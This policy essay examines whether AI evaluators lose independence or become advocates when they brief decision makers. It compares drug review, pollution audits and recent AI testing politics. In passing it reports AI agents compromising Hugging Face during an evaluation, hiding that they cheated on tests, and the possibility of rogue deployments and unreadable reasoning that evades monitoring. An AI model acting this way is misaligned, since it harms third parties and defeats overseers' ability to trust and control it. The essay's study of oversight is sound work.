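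*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the FDA awarded 22 of these vouchers but none after Makary left. The health department says the programme continues, but its future depends partly on who runs the agency. Makary's temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, had resigned by December, and Sara Brenner became the next acting commissioner, according to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026). Written reviews matter more when commissioners change this often, because a new commissioner can read what the staff thought before the previous one arrived.

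Advisory committees can also fail as a check. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA convened them less often over time, and a committee's independence depends on its members. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a committee narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantial evidence that they were safe or effective. The week before, FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS. An administration that dislikes its reviewers' advice can look for outside experts who disagree with them, so a favourable committee vote shouldn't replace the reviewers' own published opinion.

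### Written dissent in AI evaluation

Written dissent didn't stop any of the three approvals, but other people could use it. The aducanumab committee used Massie's analysis to question the FDA, and doctors and insurers could read the reviewers' objections before deciding whether to prescribe or pay for a drug. The objections were also specific enough to test against later evidence. Unger's claim that a few thousandths of the normal amount of dystrophin was unlikely to help patients is much more useful than a general statement that he was "uncomfortable" with approval. The directors also had to give their reasons, so readers can check whether those reasons turned out to be sound.

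An AI company could copy much of this. Before briefing the chief executive, the head of a testing team could sign and date a written conclusion that includes what evidence would change it. A chief executive who decided otherwise would reply in writing, and the board would get both documents. Anthropic already does something similar with the critics' comments on its Risk Report. The order matters most, because if the evaluators learn what the chief executive wants before they write, the record may show an agreement that didn't exist.

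The largest difference between drug review and AI evaluation is that a company can't sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval, so it has to hand over its data and answer the reviewers' questions. In most places, an AI developer can release a model without anyone's permission. If a government evaluator objects, there may be no decision maker who can stop the release, and an evaluator inside the company has to object to an employer that profits from it. Unger could appeal his boss's decision and keep his job, but an outside evaluator who depends on the developer for access can't count on keeping that access after objecting.

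AI evaluation also has no equivalent of the standard drug trial. Everyone agreed that the larger Elevidys trial had missed its main goal, because Sarepta had named the goal in advance and compared the therapy with a placebo. Marks therefore had to explain in public why he was approving the therapy anyway. Executives who dislike an AI test's result can more easily say that the test was unrealistic or that a different one matters more, and they may not need to overrule anybody. Until developers and evaluators agree in advance on the main test and the passing result, a written dissent has to cover the choice of test as well as the conclusion.

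## Does close contact make evaluators less independent?

Fear of losing access to a developer's models may also threaten an outside AI evaluator's independence, even if the evaluator never meets the developer's executives.

The main causes of capture are payment, the hope of future access or employment, and familiarity. Each can bias an evaluator towards the company it assesses or the government it serves. Only familiarity depends directly on contact, so preventing evaluators from talking to decision makers may not reduce the other two.

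### Money, access and familiarity

An evaluator that a developer hires anew for each model has a reason to please the developer. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. A government institute has a similar problem if the minister who hears its findings also sets its budget.

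Evaluators who take no money may still want something. METR, for instance, acknowledged that its need for good relations with developers had affected how it handled redactions. Individual researchers may hope for a job at the company they are assessing, which can often pay far more than a non-profit or a government institute. Evaluators in government might want a promotion or just an invitation to the next meeting.

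Familiarity can bias evaluators even when they expect no reward. After months of working with a developer's safety team, they know the reasons for its compromises and may find it awkward to call one reckless. The psychologist Max Bazerman and his colleagues argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed the work of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, whose examiners worked inside the largest banks. One employee told him that capture had set in within three weeks. The FDA staff who worked with Biogen on its aducanumab data may also have found it hard to stay impartial.

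In a 2016 study of nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply global brands, Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill found that auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, and also when the factory paid for the audit. These are only correlations, but repairs between visits wouldn't by themselves explain the first one, because a new auditor would have seen them too.

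Intermediaries are open to all three pressures. A developer's head of safety gets a salary and usually shares from the company, may want a promotion, and sees the product team every day. A civil servant who summarises findings for a minister may depend on that minister's good opinion. The Morton Thiokol executives who overruled their engineers before the Challenger launch were selling boosters to NASA. So an intermediary can protect an evaluator from pressure and then give in to the same pressure. This protection works better if the intermediary and the evaluator depend on different people.

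### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on capture comes from Gujarat, India, which since 1996 has required many of its dirtier factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit three times a year, for about a day each, to measure air and water pollution, and send their report to the factory and the state regulator. Under the original system, factories chose and paid their own auditors. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), much less than taking the measurements would cost.

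Duflo and her colleagues randomly picked about half of 473 factories and worked with the regulator to change the system for them. For two years, the researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

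Under the old system, auditors invented results. They reported that 7% of particle readings from factory boilers exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account from the economists' research network, puts the fall at 28%. The reduction came from the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for them. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Honest audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly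 where factories expected punishment.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly on factories in the reformed group, so the improvement can't have come only from hiring more honest auditors. This suggests that an AI evaluator's terms of employment may matter more than the character of its staff.

The experiment changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work, but not whom they briefed. Auditors were supposed to visit factories equally often in both groups, so they became much more honest without having less contact with the factories. But three days a year at a factory is hardly close contact, and the experiment can't show what happens to an evaluator who works in the developer's office for a year.

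It is also hard to tell which change mattered most, because the factories got them all together. The bonus probably helped, since reported pollution jumped when it began, but the researchers didn't assign it at random. The test lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the engineers who repeat the readings might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

Gujarat extended the reforms to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors at random and factories pay a fixed price. So a company can still pay for its own assessment, as long as it can't choose its auditor or bargain over the fee.

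By contrast, Illinois's SB 315 requires large AI developers to hire their own auditors, much as Gujarat's factories did before the reforms. AI auditors have more public reputation to lose than a small firm that tests factory smoke, so they may behave better. But Duflo and colleagues point out that reputation didn't reliably keep American financial auditors or credit rating agencies honest, even though a few well-known firms dominated those markets. Illinois could keep the annual audit and have a public body assign the auditors.

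A central fund would be less useful where developers can refuse an evaluation. In Gujarat, the regulator could close a factory that failed to submit an audit, yet about 30% of the factories submitted none in a typical year. An AI developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can often refuse access to an unreleased model.

### CAISSI and the White House

A central fund also gives power to whoever runs it. If a government runs it, the evaluator may favour the government instead of the companies. CAISI, the American testing centre, doesn't depend on fees from developers, but it had a difficult 2026. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and has a budget of only $10 million a year.

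In April the centre hired Collin Burns as director, but he left within a week. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) cites sources who told The Washington Post that officials had pushed Burns out because he used to work at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Trump administration. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, and nobody gave a reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the centre still had no permanent leader.

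It would be reasonable to temporarily bar a former Anthropic employee from judging Anthropic's models. But if the sources are right, officials removed Burns over a political quarrel. Future directors may conclude that they will lose their jobs if they seem friendly to a company the White House dislikes.

Meanwhile the White House was becoming more involved in the centre. Around April Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, invited two White House officials, science policy head Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. By October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the technology news site The Information. The following month the Associated Press reported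 the request for staff to report informally to the White House, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

The hope that closer ties will give the centre more prominence and money has some basis. Prominence matters because even an independent evaluator will have little effect if nobody consults it. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. The centre had been on the margins. Сизов writes that in June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models for part of the month, but that CAISSI, which belongs to the same department, wasn't central to the dispute. The following month the White House launched a cybersecurity programme called Gold Eagle, and CAISSI wasn't among the federal bodies it named.

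The critics' fear that evaluators will soften their findings is also reasonable, because the White House wants American companies to stay ahead in AI, which gives it a reason to prefer reassuring results. In September Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but ABC News reported that his administration hadn't said how it would monitor them. The administration also declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement in September with a non-profit that had sued for information, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came from Cairncross's office, one of the two that would oversee the CAISSI officials.

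The Associated Press reported fears about altered findings but no example of one. It is also unclear whether the White House ended the centre's public reports. They had stopped by August, after Lutnick's invitation but before the plan to move staff became public.

It is more worrying that CAISSI has stopped publishing than that it now reports more directly to the White House. When evaluators report informally and publish nothing, outsiders can't tell whether an official asked them to soften a finding. CAISSI could avoid much of the suspicion this creates by publishing its conclusions when it is safe to do so, as the European Food Safety Authority does. The Associated Press compared CAISSI with the federal agency that crash-tests cars and shares its data with the public.

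### The dispute over METR's ties

Critics have also accused independent evaluators of being too close to the companies. Curi reports that critics have singled out individuals at METR for their ties to AI developers and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Many of its members consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most important risks.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and one of the lead outside investigators of the break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR. METR has said that it takes no funding from the leading AI developers, and a spokesperson added that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

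METR's reply deals well with payment and with the suggestion that someone investigated a company while their spouse sat on its foundation's board, but it doesn't address friendship, future jobs or METR's need for access to models. Those concerns are harder to answer because an evaluator can't easily prove that it would have written the same report about strangers.

METR's critics worry that an evaluator who fears an AI catastrophe may overstate a danger, and that one with friends at the developer may understate it. These biases won't necessarily cancel out, but METR's conclusions about Anthropic don't clearly fit either one. It judged the company's February argument inadequate and its August wording too reassuring, yet both times it agreed that the risk was low.

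The alternatives to METR also have problems. Contractors such as Booz Allen have customers they want to keep. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models. Rivals would have a strong reason to look for faults, but they would also learn each other's secrets, and Curi reports that some people think the idea is unlikely because competition is so fierce. A former Trump adviser proposed John Carmack, a famous programmer. Carmack might have no stake in the results, but one person couldn't assess every leading model.

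Evaluators can also share a developer's assumptions without personal ties to it. Curi points out that some evaluation methods grew out of efforts to market new models, for example by showing how well they do on coding and mathematics tests. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, said that many evaluations don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their answers vary with the prompt. Even new, independent evaluators would miss these problems if they ran the same tests.

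### What the safeguards cost

Rotation moves evaluators on before they get too comfortable. The US nuclear regulator has long limited its resident inspectors to seven years at one power plant. But rotation can't do much if the next company also chooses its own evaluator. Gujarat's original rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and false reports were common anyway.

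Rotation also takes more time away from evaluation when a company's systems take long to learn. An evaluator who needs three months to learn them spends a quarter of a one-year assignment learning, but only a twelfth of a three-year one. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments of AI developers to run continuously because the technology changes fast. A team could keep its knowledge by rotating a few people at a time. METR has six researchers embedded at Anthropic, so replacing two each year would limit each of them to three years and always leave four who know the systems.

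Cooling-off periods reduce the influence that the prospect of a future job has on an evaluator. An evaluator might agree not to work for the developer for a year after leaving the assessment, and someone who joins from a developer might agree not to assess it for the same period. Charnock and colleagues mention cooling-off periods as a way to protect trade secrets, which would also keep evaluators away from the host's competitors for a time. If an evaluator spent a year at one developer and then had to wait six months before starting at another, a third of each cycle would pass without embedded work. The evaluator could test public models during that time, but few people can do the embedded work. Long bans may also put off the applicants with the most useful experience.

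A former Anthropic engineer may be the person at METR who best understands Anthropic's monitoring system. The engineer could explain the system to colleagues during a cooling-off period without helping to decide whether it is good enough. A cooling-off rule should apply equally to people from every company and have a fixed end date, so that officials can't use it against a company they dislike.

Disclosing interests is much less burdensome, though evaluators and their families lose some privacy. A report could list its writers' recent employers, shareholdings, and close relatives at the company or a competitor. But readers may not know how much to discount what they read. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more if the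 estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. So a chief executive who is told about an evaluator's conflict of interest still needs someone else to check the finding.

A colleague who has never worked at the developer could do some of that checking. The colleague would write down what the evidence seemed to show before reading the embedded team's conclusion, then compare the two. This would catch some of the excuses that sound reasonable only to someone who has spent months at the developer. But the developer would have to let another person see confidential material, and the colleague might need weeks to understand it. In a small organisation, the colleague is also likely to be the evaluator's friend and to depend on the same developer for access.

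Charnock and colleagues suggest using several evaluation organisations where necessary, mainly to cover all the expertise an assessment needs. A second organisation could also repeat a random sample of the first one's tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat. The engineers worked for colleges that would never audit the same factories, so they had no future business there to protect. Few AI evaluators could rule out future business with a leading developer. Repeating a fifth of the automated tests would be fairly easy, but repeating a judgement based on months of conversations with staff would be much harder.

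Evaluators would also need some protection against losing access. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on access rights before an assessment begins and having the developer give reasons for any refusal. A developer could go further and guarantee access for two years, with an outside panel to decide whether it may dismiss an evaluator early. This would prevent the developer from quietly replacing an evaluator whose findings it disliked, though it might have to keep a slow or careless one until the panel decided.

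## Do evaluators who brief decision makers become advocates?

Even evaluators who don't depend on any developer may have entered the field because they fear what AI might do, and meeting a decision maker gives them a good chance to ask for action.

### Four ways to advise

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke described four roles for experts. A pure scientist publishes results and takes no part in how they are used. A science arbiter answers decision makers' factual questions. An issue advocate argues for one course of action. An honest broker sets out the available options and what the evidence implies about each.

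Suppose a regulator is considering a model that helps chemists with dangerous compounds. A pure scientist would publish the test scores. An arbiter would tell the regulator, if asked, how much the model helps someone with a chemistry degree. An advocate would say the company should keep the model off the market. An honest broker would compare the options of releasing the model, adding filters, restricting it to vetted laboratories, and delaying it, then let the regulator choose.

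Pielke considered all four roles legitimate. He objected to "stealth issue advocacy", in which experts present a policy preference as if it followed from the science alone. The claim "this model is too dangerous to release" depends on how much risk the speaker would accept in return for the model's benefits, even though it sounds like a test result.

Leaving things out can have the same effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises METR's conclusions about AI agents inside four leading companies early that year. The agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. An evaluator who wanted stricter rules could truthfully tell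 a minister about the risk of a small deployment and the trend, but leave out that the agents couldn't have hidden a large one.

Pielke thought facts could settle a decision if people shared a goal and the uncertainty was low. For example, people in the path of a tornado mainly need to know where it is heading. Facts alone can't settle an argument about abortion, because people disagree about values. AI evaluators deal with both kinds of decision. If they find a one-line prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, hardly anyone at the company will object to fixing it. But a capability score alone can't settle whether to pause AI development, because much of that disagreement is about values.

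Honest brokering is hard for one person, and Pielke thought groups with a mix of views usually did it better. Someone also has to decide which options to include, and leaving out "release it as planned" or "stop training" narrows the decision maker's choice.

### How a briefing invites advocacy

Once an evaluator has explained a result, the decision maker is likely to ask "what would you do?", and refusing to answer can seem evasive. But any answer mixes the evidence with the evaluator's own values. In a 2011 study, Peter Ubel and colleagues gave American doctors the same facts about two treatments for colon cancer, one of which had a higher death rate but fewer lasting side effects. About 38% of the doctors who imagined they were the patient chose the treatment with the higher death rate, but only about 25% of those advising a patient recommended it. A minister may likewise get a different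 answer depending on whether the question is what the evaluator would do or what the minister should do.

Decision makers also choose whom to hear. Ten evaluators might study the same evidence and put the chance of a serious incident at 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 3%, 4%, 5%, 5%, 8% and 12%, an average of 4.5%. A senator who wants a new law invites the two most worried evaluators, whose estimates average 10%, while an opponent invites the two least worried, whose estimates average 1.5%. None of the evaluators has exaggerated, but those who want to be invited back may learn which estimates lead to invitations.

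In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private bipartisan briefing for senators. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, Max Tegmark, a physicist who has campaigned for a pause in AI development, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Semafor reported that Sanders was already planning a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, so even a careful account of the investigation could sound like an argument for the bill. Because the meeting was private, it was also hard for outsiders to tell whether a speaker had gone beyond the evidence.

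Evaluators may also turn to advocacy because decision makers don't act on their findings. In 1988 James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told a Senate committee that he was 99% confident the world was really warming. Emissions kept rising. Police arrested him at a protest against coal mining in 2009, and he left NASA in 2013 to campaign more freely. Many other scientists briefed Congress on the climate without becoming campaigners, so Hansen's path is only one possible outcome.

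In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht describes how evaluators can also lose credibility when a company doesn't act on their results. When evaluators report an alarming result but the company releases the model anyway and nothing terrible happens, opponents of regulation can cite the episode as a false alarm, even if the evaluators never said the company should hold the model back. An evaluator who has been through this a few times might well decide to be blunter.

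### The advocate nobody sees

Intermediaries also become advocates, and it is harder to catch them. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, complained in his memoirs that officials liked to offer a president three options of which only the middle one was realistic. A civil servant briefing a minister on an AI model could do the same by offering "ban it", "add safeguards" and "do nothing", which would steer the minister towards safeguards while seeming to leave the choice open.

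Sending evaluators' findings through an intermediary doesn't remove advocacy from the advice, and it may hide whose advocacy it is. Outsiders can compare an evaluator's testimony with their published report, but they rarely see a minister's private brief until an inquiry or a leak. The minister may not realise the intermediary has added anything. If a head of safety writes "the evaluators' results support a release in March", the chief executive may think the evaluators recommended March.

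### Two evaluators before the Senate

On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists Chris Painter, the president of METR, and Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, as witnesses. The other witnesses included a law professor, a cybersecurity executive and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting non-profit.

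The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, had already opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and called its decision to keep testing reckless, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. The day before the hearing, he announced plans for a bill to make developers liable for reckless design. He had invited Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). No developer was on the panel to challenge the evaluators' account.

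Painter presented himself mainly as what Pielke would call an arbiter. He opened *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) by stressing policymakers' need for "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports the figures he gave. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 helped compromise Hugging Face. The agents also spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on the tests.

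Hobbhahn gave the senators findings, forecasts and proposals. He asked Congress to consider requiring embedded evaluations throughout a model's development, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. He also wanted requirements for monitoring, control and human-readable model reasoning, and an effort to make AI training as predictable as other kinds of engineering.

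The table sorts some of their statements.

| Statement | Kind | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Painter: about 700 agents took part in the attack | Observation | METR's investigation |
| Painter: the attack was an offshoot of a more ambitious goal | Observation with interpretation | What the agents wrote and did, and what investigators inferred about their aims |
| Hobbhahn: researchers already see models scheming | Observation with interpretation | Tests and incidents, and a view of what the models knew and wanted |
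| Hobbhahn: developers could fully automate AI research within two years | Risk judgement | Recent trends, and whether they continue |
| Hobbhahn: recent incidents are "warning shots" | Risk judgement | Whether worse incidents are likely to follow |
| Hobbhahn: Congress should consider requiring embedded evaluations | Policy recommendation | The risk judgements, the cost of the rule and a view of what government should do |

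Hobbhahn's recommendations were clearly not test results, but statements that mix observation with interpretation are harder to judge. Apollo uses "scheming" to mean that a model knowingly deceives people to pursue its own goals, which is a claim about the model's knowledge and aims as well as its behaviour. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an AISI report that criticised many scheming tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. The evidence has improved since then. Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 had comparison runs, and the agents in the Hugging Face case hid their cheating without anyone staging a scenario to provoke it. Even so, a senator who hears "scheming" may picture something more like a human conspirator than the evidence supports.

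Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, also argued that capabilities were outpacing alignment. He pointed out that Anthropic's Claude had sped up the code for training a small model threefold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026. That is a clear observation about one task, but concluding that alignment is falling behind also requires judging how fast alignment research is moving, and nobody has a comparable number for that.

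Evaluators can shorten their answers further when they take questions live. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form humans could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. He explained that researchers studying one OpenAI model the year before had seen reasoning that wasn't entirely in English and that people couldn't fully understand. But METR had concluded from its work in early 2026 that the most advanced models still relied on natural language for hard tasks, so monitoring their reasoning was likely to work. Both can be right, since a model's reasoning can be partly unreadable and still reveal a lot. A senator who remembered only "minus 12 months" would probably think that monitoring had already failed.

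Gallego's side then asked about monitoring and regulating such systems, and Hobbhahn said researchers had no reliable technical solution. He said one could train other models to interpret the unreadable language, but that seemed "very brittle". The same person can change roles several times in an hour, and here Hobbhahn was acting as an arbiter, because he assessed an option without telling the senators which law to pass.

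In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), Kokotajlo clearly marked where he moved from forecasting to advocacy. He first gave his "personal" guess of about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. Later he announced "two immediate policy recommendations", which were much more transparency and a cut in the share of computing power that leading developers spend on AI research, from around half to perhaps 10%. Because he labeled these as recommendations, a senator could accept his account of the danger and still reject the 10% figure.

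METR also wants companies to track incidents in which agents act against users' intentions, escape test environments or fake results, and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It had documented 44 such incidents. Evaluators know better than almost anyone what access an investigation needs, but they would also get more work if Congress took their advice, as Apollo would if embedded evaluations became compulsory.

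### Does advocacy cost an expert trust?

Many scientists avoid recommending policies because they expect to lose credibility. John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether they would in an experiment published in 2017. They randomly assigned 1,235 Americans to read one of six Facebook posts by a fictional climate scientist. One post reported a recent finding, one described the risks of climate change, one discussed the pros and cons of possible policies, and one urged action in general. The other two each promoted a specific policy, either limiting carbon dioxide from power plants or building more nuclear power stations.

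Only the nuclear post reduced the scientist's credibility. People who read the call for carbon dioxide limits trusted him about as much as those who read the plain finding, and none of the posts significantly changed trust in climate scientists generally. So his credibility seemed to depend more on which policy he recommended than on whether he recommended one. But the experiment had only about 200 people per post, so it could easily have missed a small loss of trust. It also tested the effect of reading a single post, whereas an AI evaluator might spend a year urging a minister to take the same action.

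Later research found greater harm in some cases. In an experiment Floyd Jiuyun Zhang reported in 2023, some Americans were shown that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who saw the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less and were much less likely to request its articles on Covid vaccines. Their trust in scientists in general also fell. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and the experiment found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates. Endorsing a politician is far more partisan than recommending a safety test, but if an evaluator comes to look like one party's expert, the other party could stop paying attention even to the evaluator's factual findings.

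Surveys suggest that the public is divided about experts' role in politics. A survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries, published in 2025 by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues, found that average trust in scientists was fairly high, at 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and that about half of respondents wanted scientists to be more involved in making policy. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, about two-thirds of Democrats but only about a third of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates. Surveys of this kind don't measure how people react to specific advice, and those who like scientists giving advice may still trust a particular scientist less after hearing advice they dislike.

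All of these studies sampled the public. Ministers and chief executives may react differently, because they meet the same evaluator repeatedly, often have a position already and can stop inviting someone who annoys them. But they are also used to hearing from people who want something, so an open recommendation may surprise them less than it would a voter. A 2004 study by Brent Steel and colleagues in the American Northwest included natural resource managers. Like the other groups surveyed, the managers tended to prefer scientists who helped incorporate research into decisions over scientists who campaigned for particular policies. The study recorded their stated preferences, so it doesn't show whom they would believe.

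### When an evaluator sees serious danger

Some people think evaluators should recommend action when they find a serious danger. The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in 2009 that scientists, like everyone else, have a duty to consider the foreseeable consequences of what they say and of being wrong. If an evaluator believes a model could help kill thousands of people, giving decision makers only a table of scores doesn't seem enough. Morton Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching Challenger, and it is hard to argue that they should have kept that to themselves.

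Evaluators who won't say which rules would work may also leave legislators hearing mostly from the companies those rules would bind, which have more at stake. Roll Call quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks about AI safety policy.

Leicht wants evaluations to lead to a clear recommendation, ranging from "don't release this at all" to releasing the model without limits. Evaluators would also say whether a result matters for the current model or mainly as a sign of where the technology is heading. Anyone could then check later whether they had really raised an alarm. Leicht suggests that another body could combine the results and make the recommendation instead. That would keep the evaluators out of politics, but the other body would need to understand the tests well enough not to misread them.

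Evaluators who make recommendations can avoid stealth advocacy by labelling them as recommendations. An evaluator might tell a minister: "Twelve of 40 beginners finished the task with the model, and six of 40 finished without it. I think that makes an attack somewhat more likely, though the trial was small. I would delay the release, because I'd accept a three-month wait to avoid even a small chance of a mass killing." A minister who is less worried about small chances, or more worried about delay, can reject the recommendation and still use the trial results. In a 2025 comment to the US government, METR put its policy proposals and the factors behind them under separate headings, so readers can more easily accept some of the evidence without the proposals.

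Labels have drawbacks. In experiments about the chemical bisphenol A, Kevin Elliott and colleagues found preliminary evidence in 2017 that scientists who acknowledge their values may lose some credibility with the public. The effect varied with whether the reader shared those values and whether the scientist's conclusion went against them. An honest label may therefore reduce an evaluator's influence, while a stealth advocate would keep theirs at least until someone noticed the advocacy. Labels also get lost when other people repeat a message, and a reporter with room for one quotation will probably choose "warning shots" over the number of agents on a message board.

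An evaluator's expertise also covers some recommendations much better than others. Hobbhahn knows a great deal about what access outside testers need, but much of the senators' argument at the hearing was about China. Joni Ernst said that China wouldn't pause if the United States did, while Gallego doubted that a government that controls the internet so tightly would let AI agents operate unchecked. Neither METR's investigation nor Apollo's tests can show how China would respond. An evaluator who recommends a pause should state their assumptions about China's response and say that they have no special knowledge of it.

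## Do decision makers act more on findings they hear first-hand?

Evaluators who brief decision makers in person risk growing too close to them or becoming advocates. The main reason to take that risk is that people expect a minister or chief executive to act more readily on a finding after hearing it from the people who made it. Policymakers often say that contact with researchers helps them. Experiments on what policymakers do are much rarer, and most test a slightly different question.

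### What policymakers say

In 2002 Simon Innvær and colleagues reviewed 24 studies, covering 2,041 interviews, of why health policymakers do or don't use research. Thirteen of the studies reported that personal contact with researchers helped, and the same number reported that timely, relevant research did. Lack of contact was the most commonly reported obstacle, appearing in 11 studies. Bedregal's summary of the review, *Personal contact with researchers may increase policy-makers' use of evidence in decision-making* (2003), is right to say only that contact "may" increase the use of evidence.

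*A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence* (Oliver, Innvær and colleagues, 2014) updated this work and found 145 studies. According to *Reducing the global burden of Preterm Birth through knowledge transfer and exchange*, 49 of those studies listed strong collaboration between researchers and policymakers as helping the use of evidence, and 63 listed good access to research.

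These counts show how many studies mentioned a factor, not how much difference it made. Officials who credit a researcher's visits may have invited the researcher because they already wanted evidence. People also remember a conversation more easily than a report that slowly changed their minds, and few officials will tell an interviewer that they ignore research. Even officials who truthfully say they used a study may have cited it only to defend a decision they had already made. The Sax Institute's review *Strategies to increase the use of evidence from research* found 115 relevant studies, but 93 were commentaries, opinion surveys or case studies, and only six had tested whether a strategy worked.

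### Mayors at a convention

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the largest field experiments, run in Brasília in late 2016 at a convention for mayors about to start a new term. The researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Trials in several countries had found that such letters work. An instructor presented the results for half an hour, took questions for 15 minutes and gave each mayor a printed summary.

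About 38% of the invited mayors attended the session. They were younger than the others and more likely to have a degree, so comparing them with the mayors who stayed away would have been misleading. The researchers instead compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, and attributed the difference to those who attended. When they phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 32% of the uninvited group were using reminders. Attending the session raised the chance of using them by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the 95% interval runs from about zero to 21 points.

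This is good evidence that research can change policy, but weak evidence about the effect of hearing from the evaluator. The instructor was an intermediary, an experienced local presenter who explained other people's trials. No group of mayors got only the printed summary, so the experiment can't show whether the meeting had any effect beyond the summary's. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a bare recommendation to send the letters might have worked just as well. And delaying the release of an AI model is more expensive and controversial than sending a reminder letter.

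Some of the information also reached the mayors' tax officials. Tax officials in the uninvited municipalities misjudged the effect of the letters by about 7 percentage points on average, and a mayor's attendance cut that error by about 1.5 points among the mayor's own officials. Presumably few of these officials had attended themselves, though the mayors had a printed summary to pass on.

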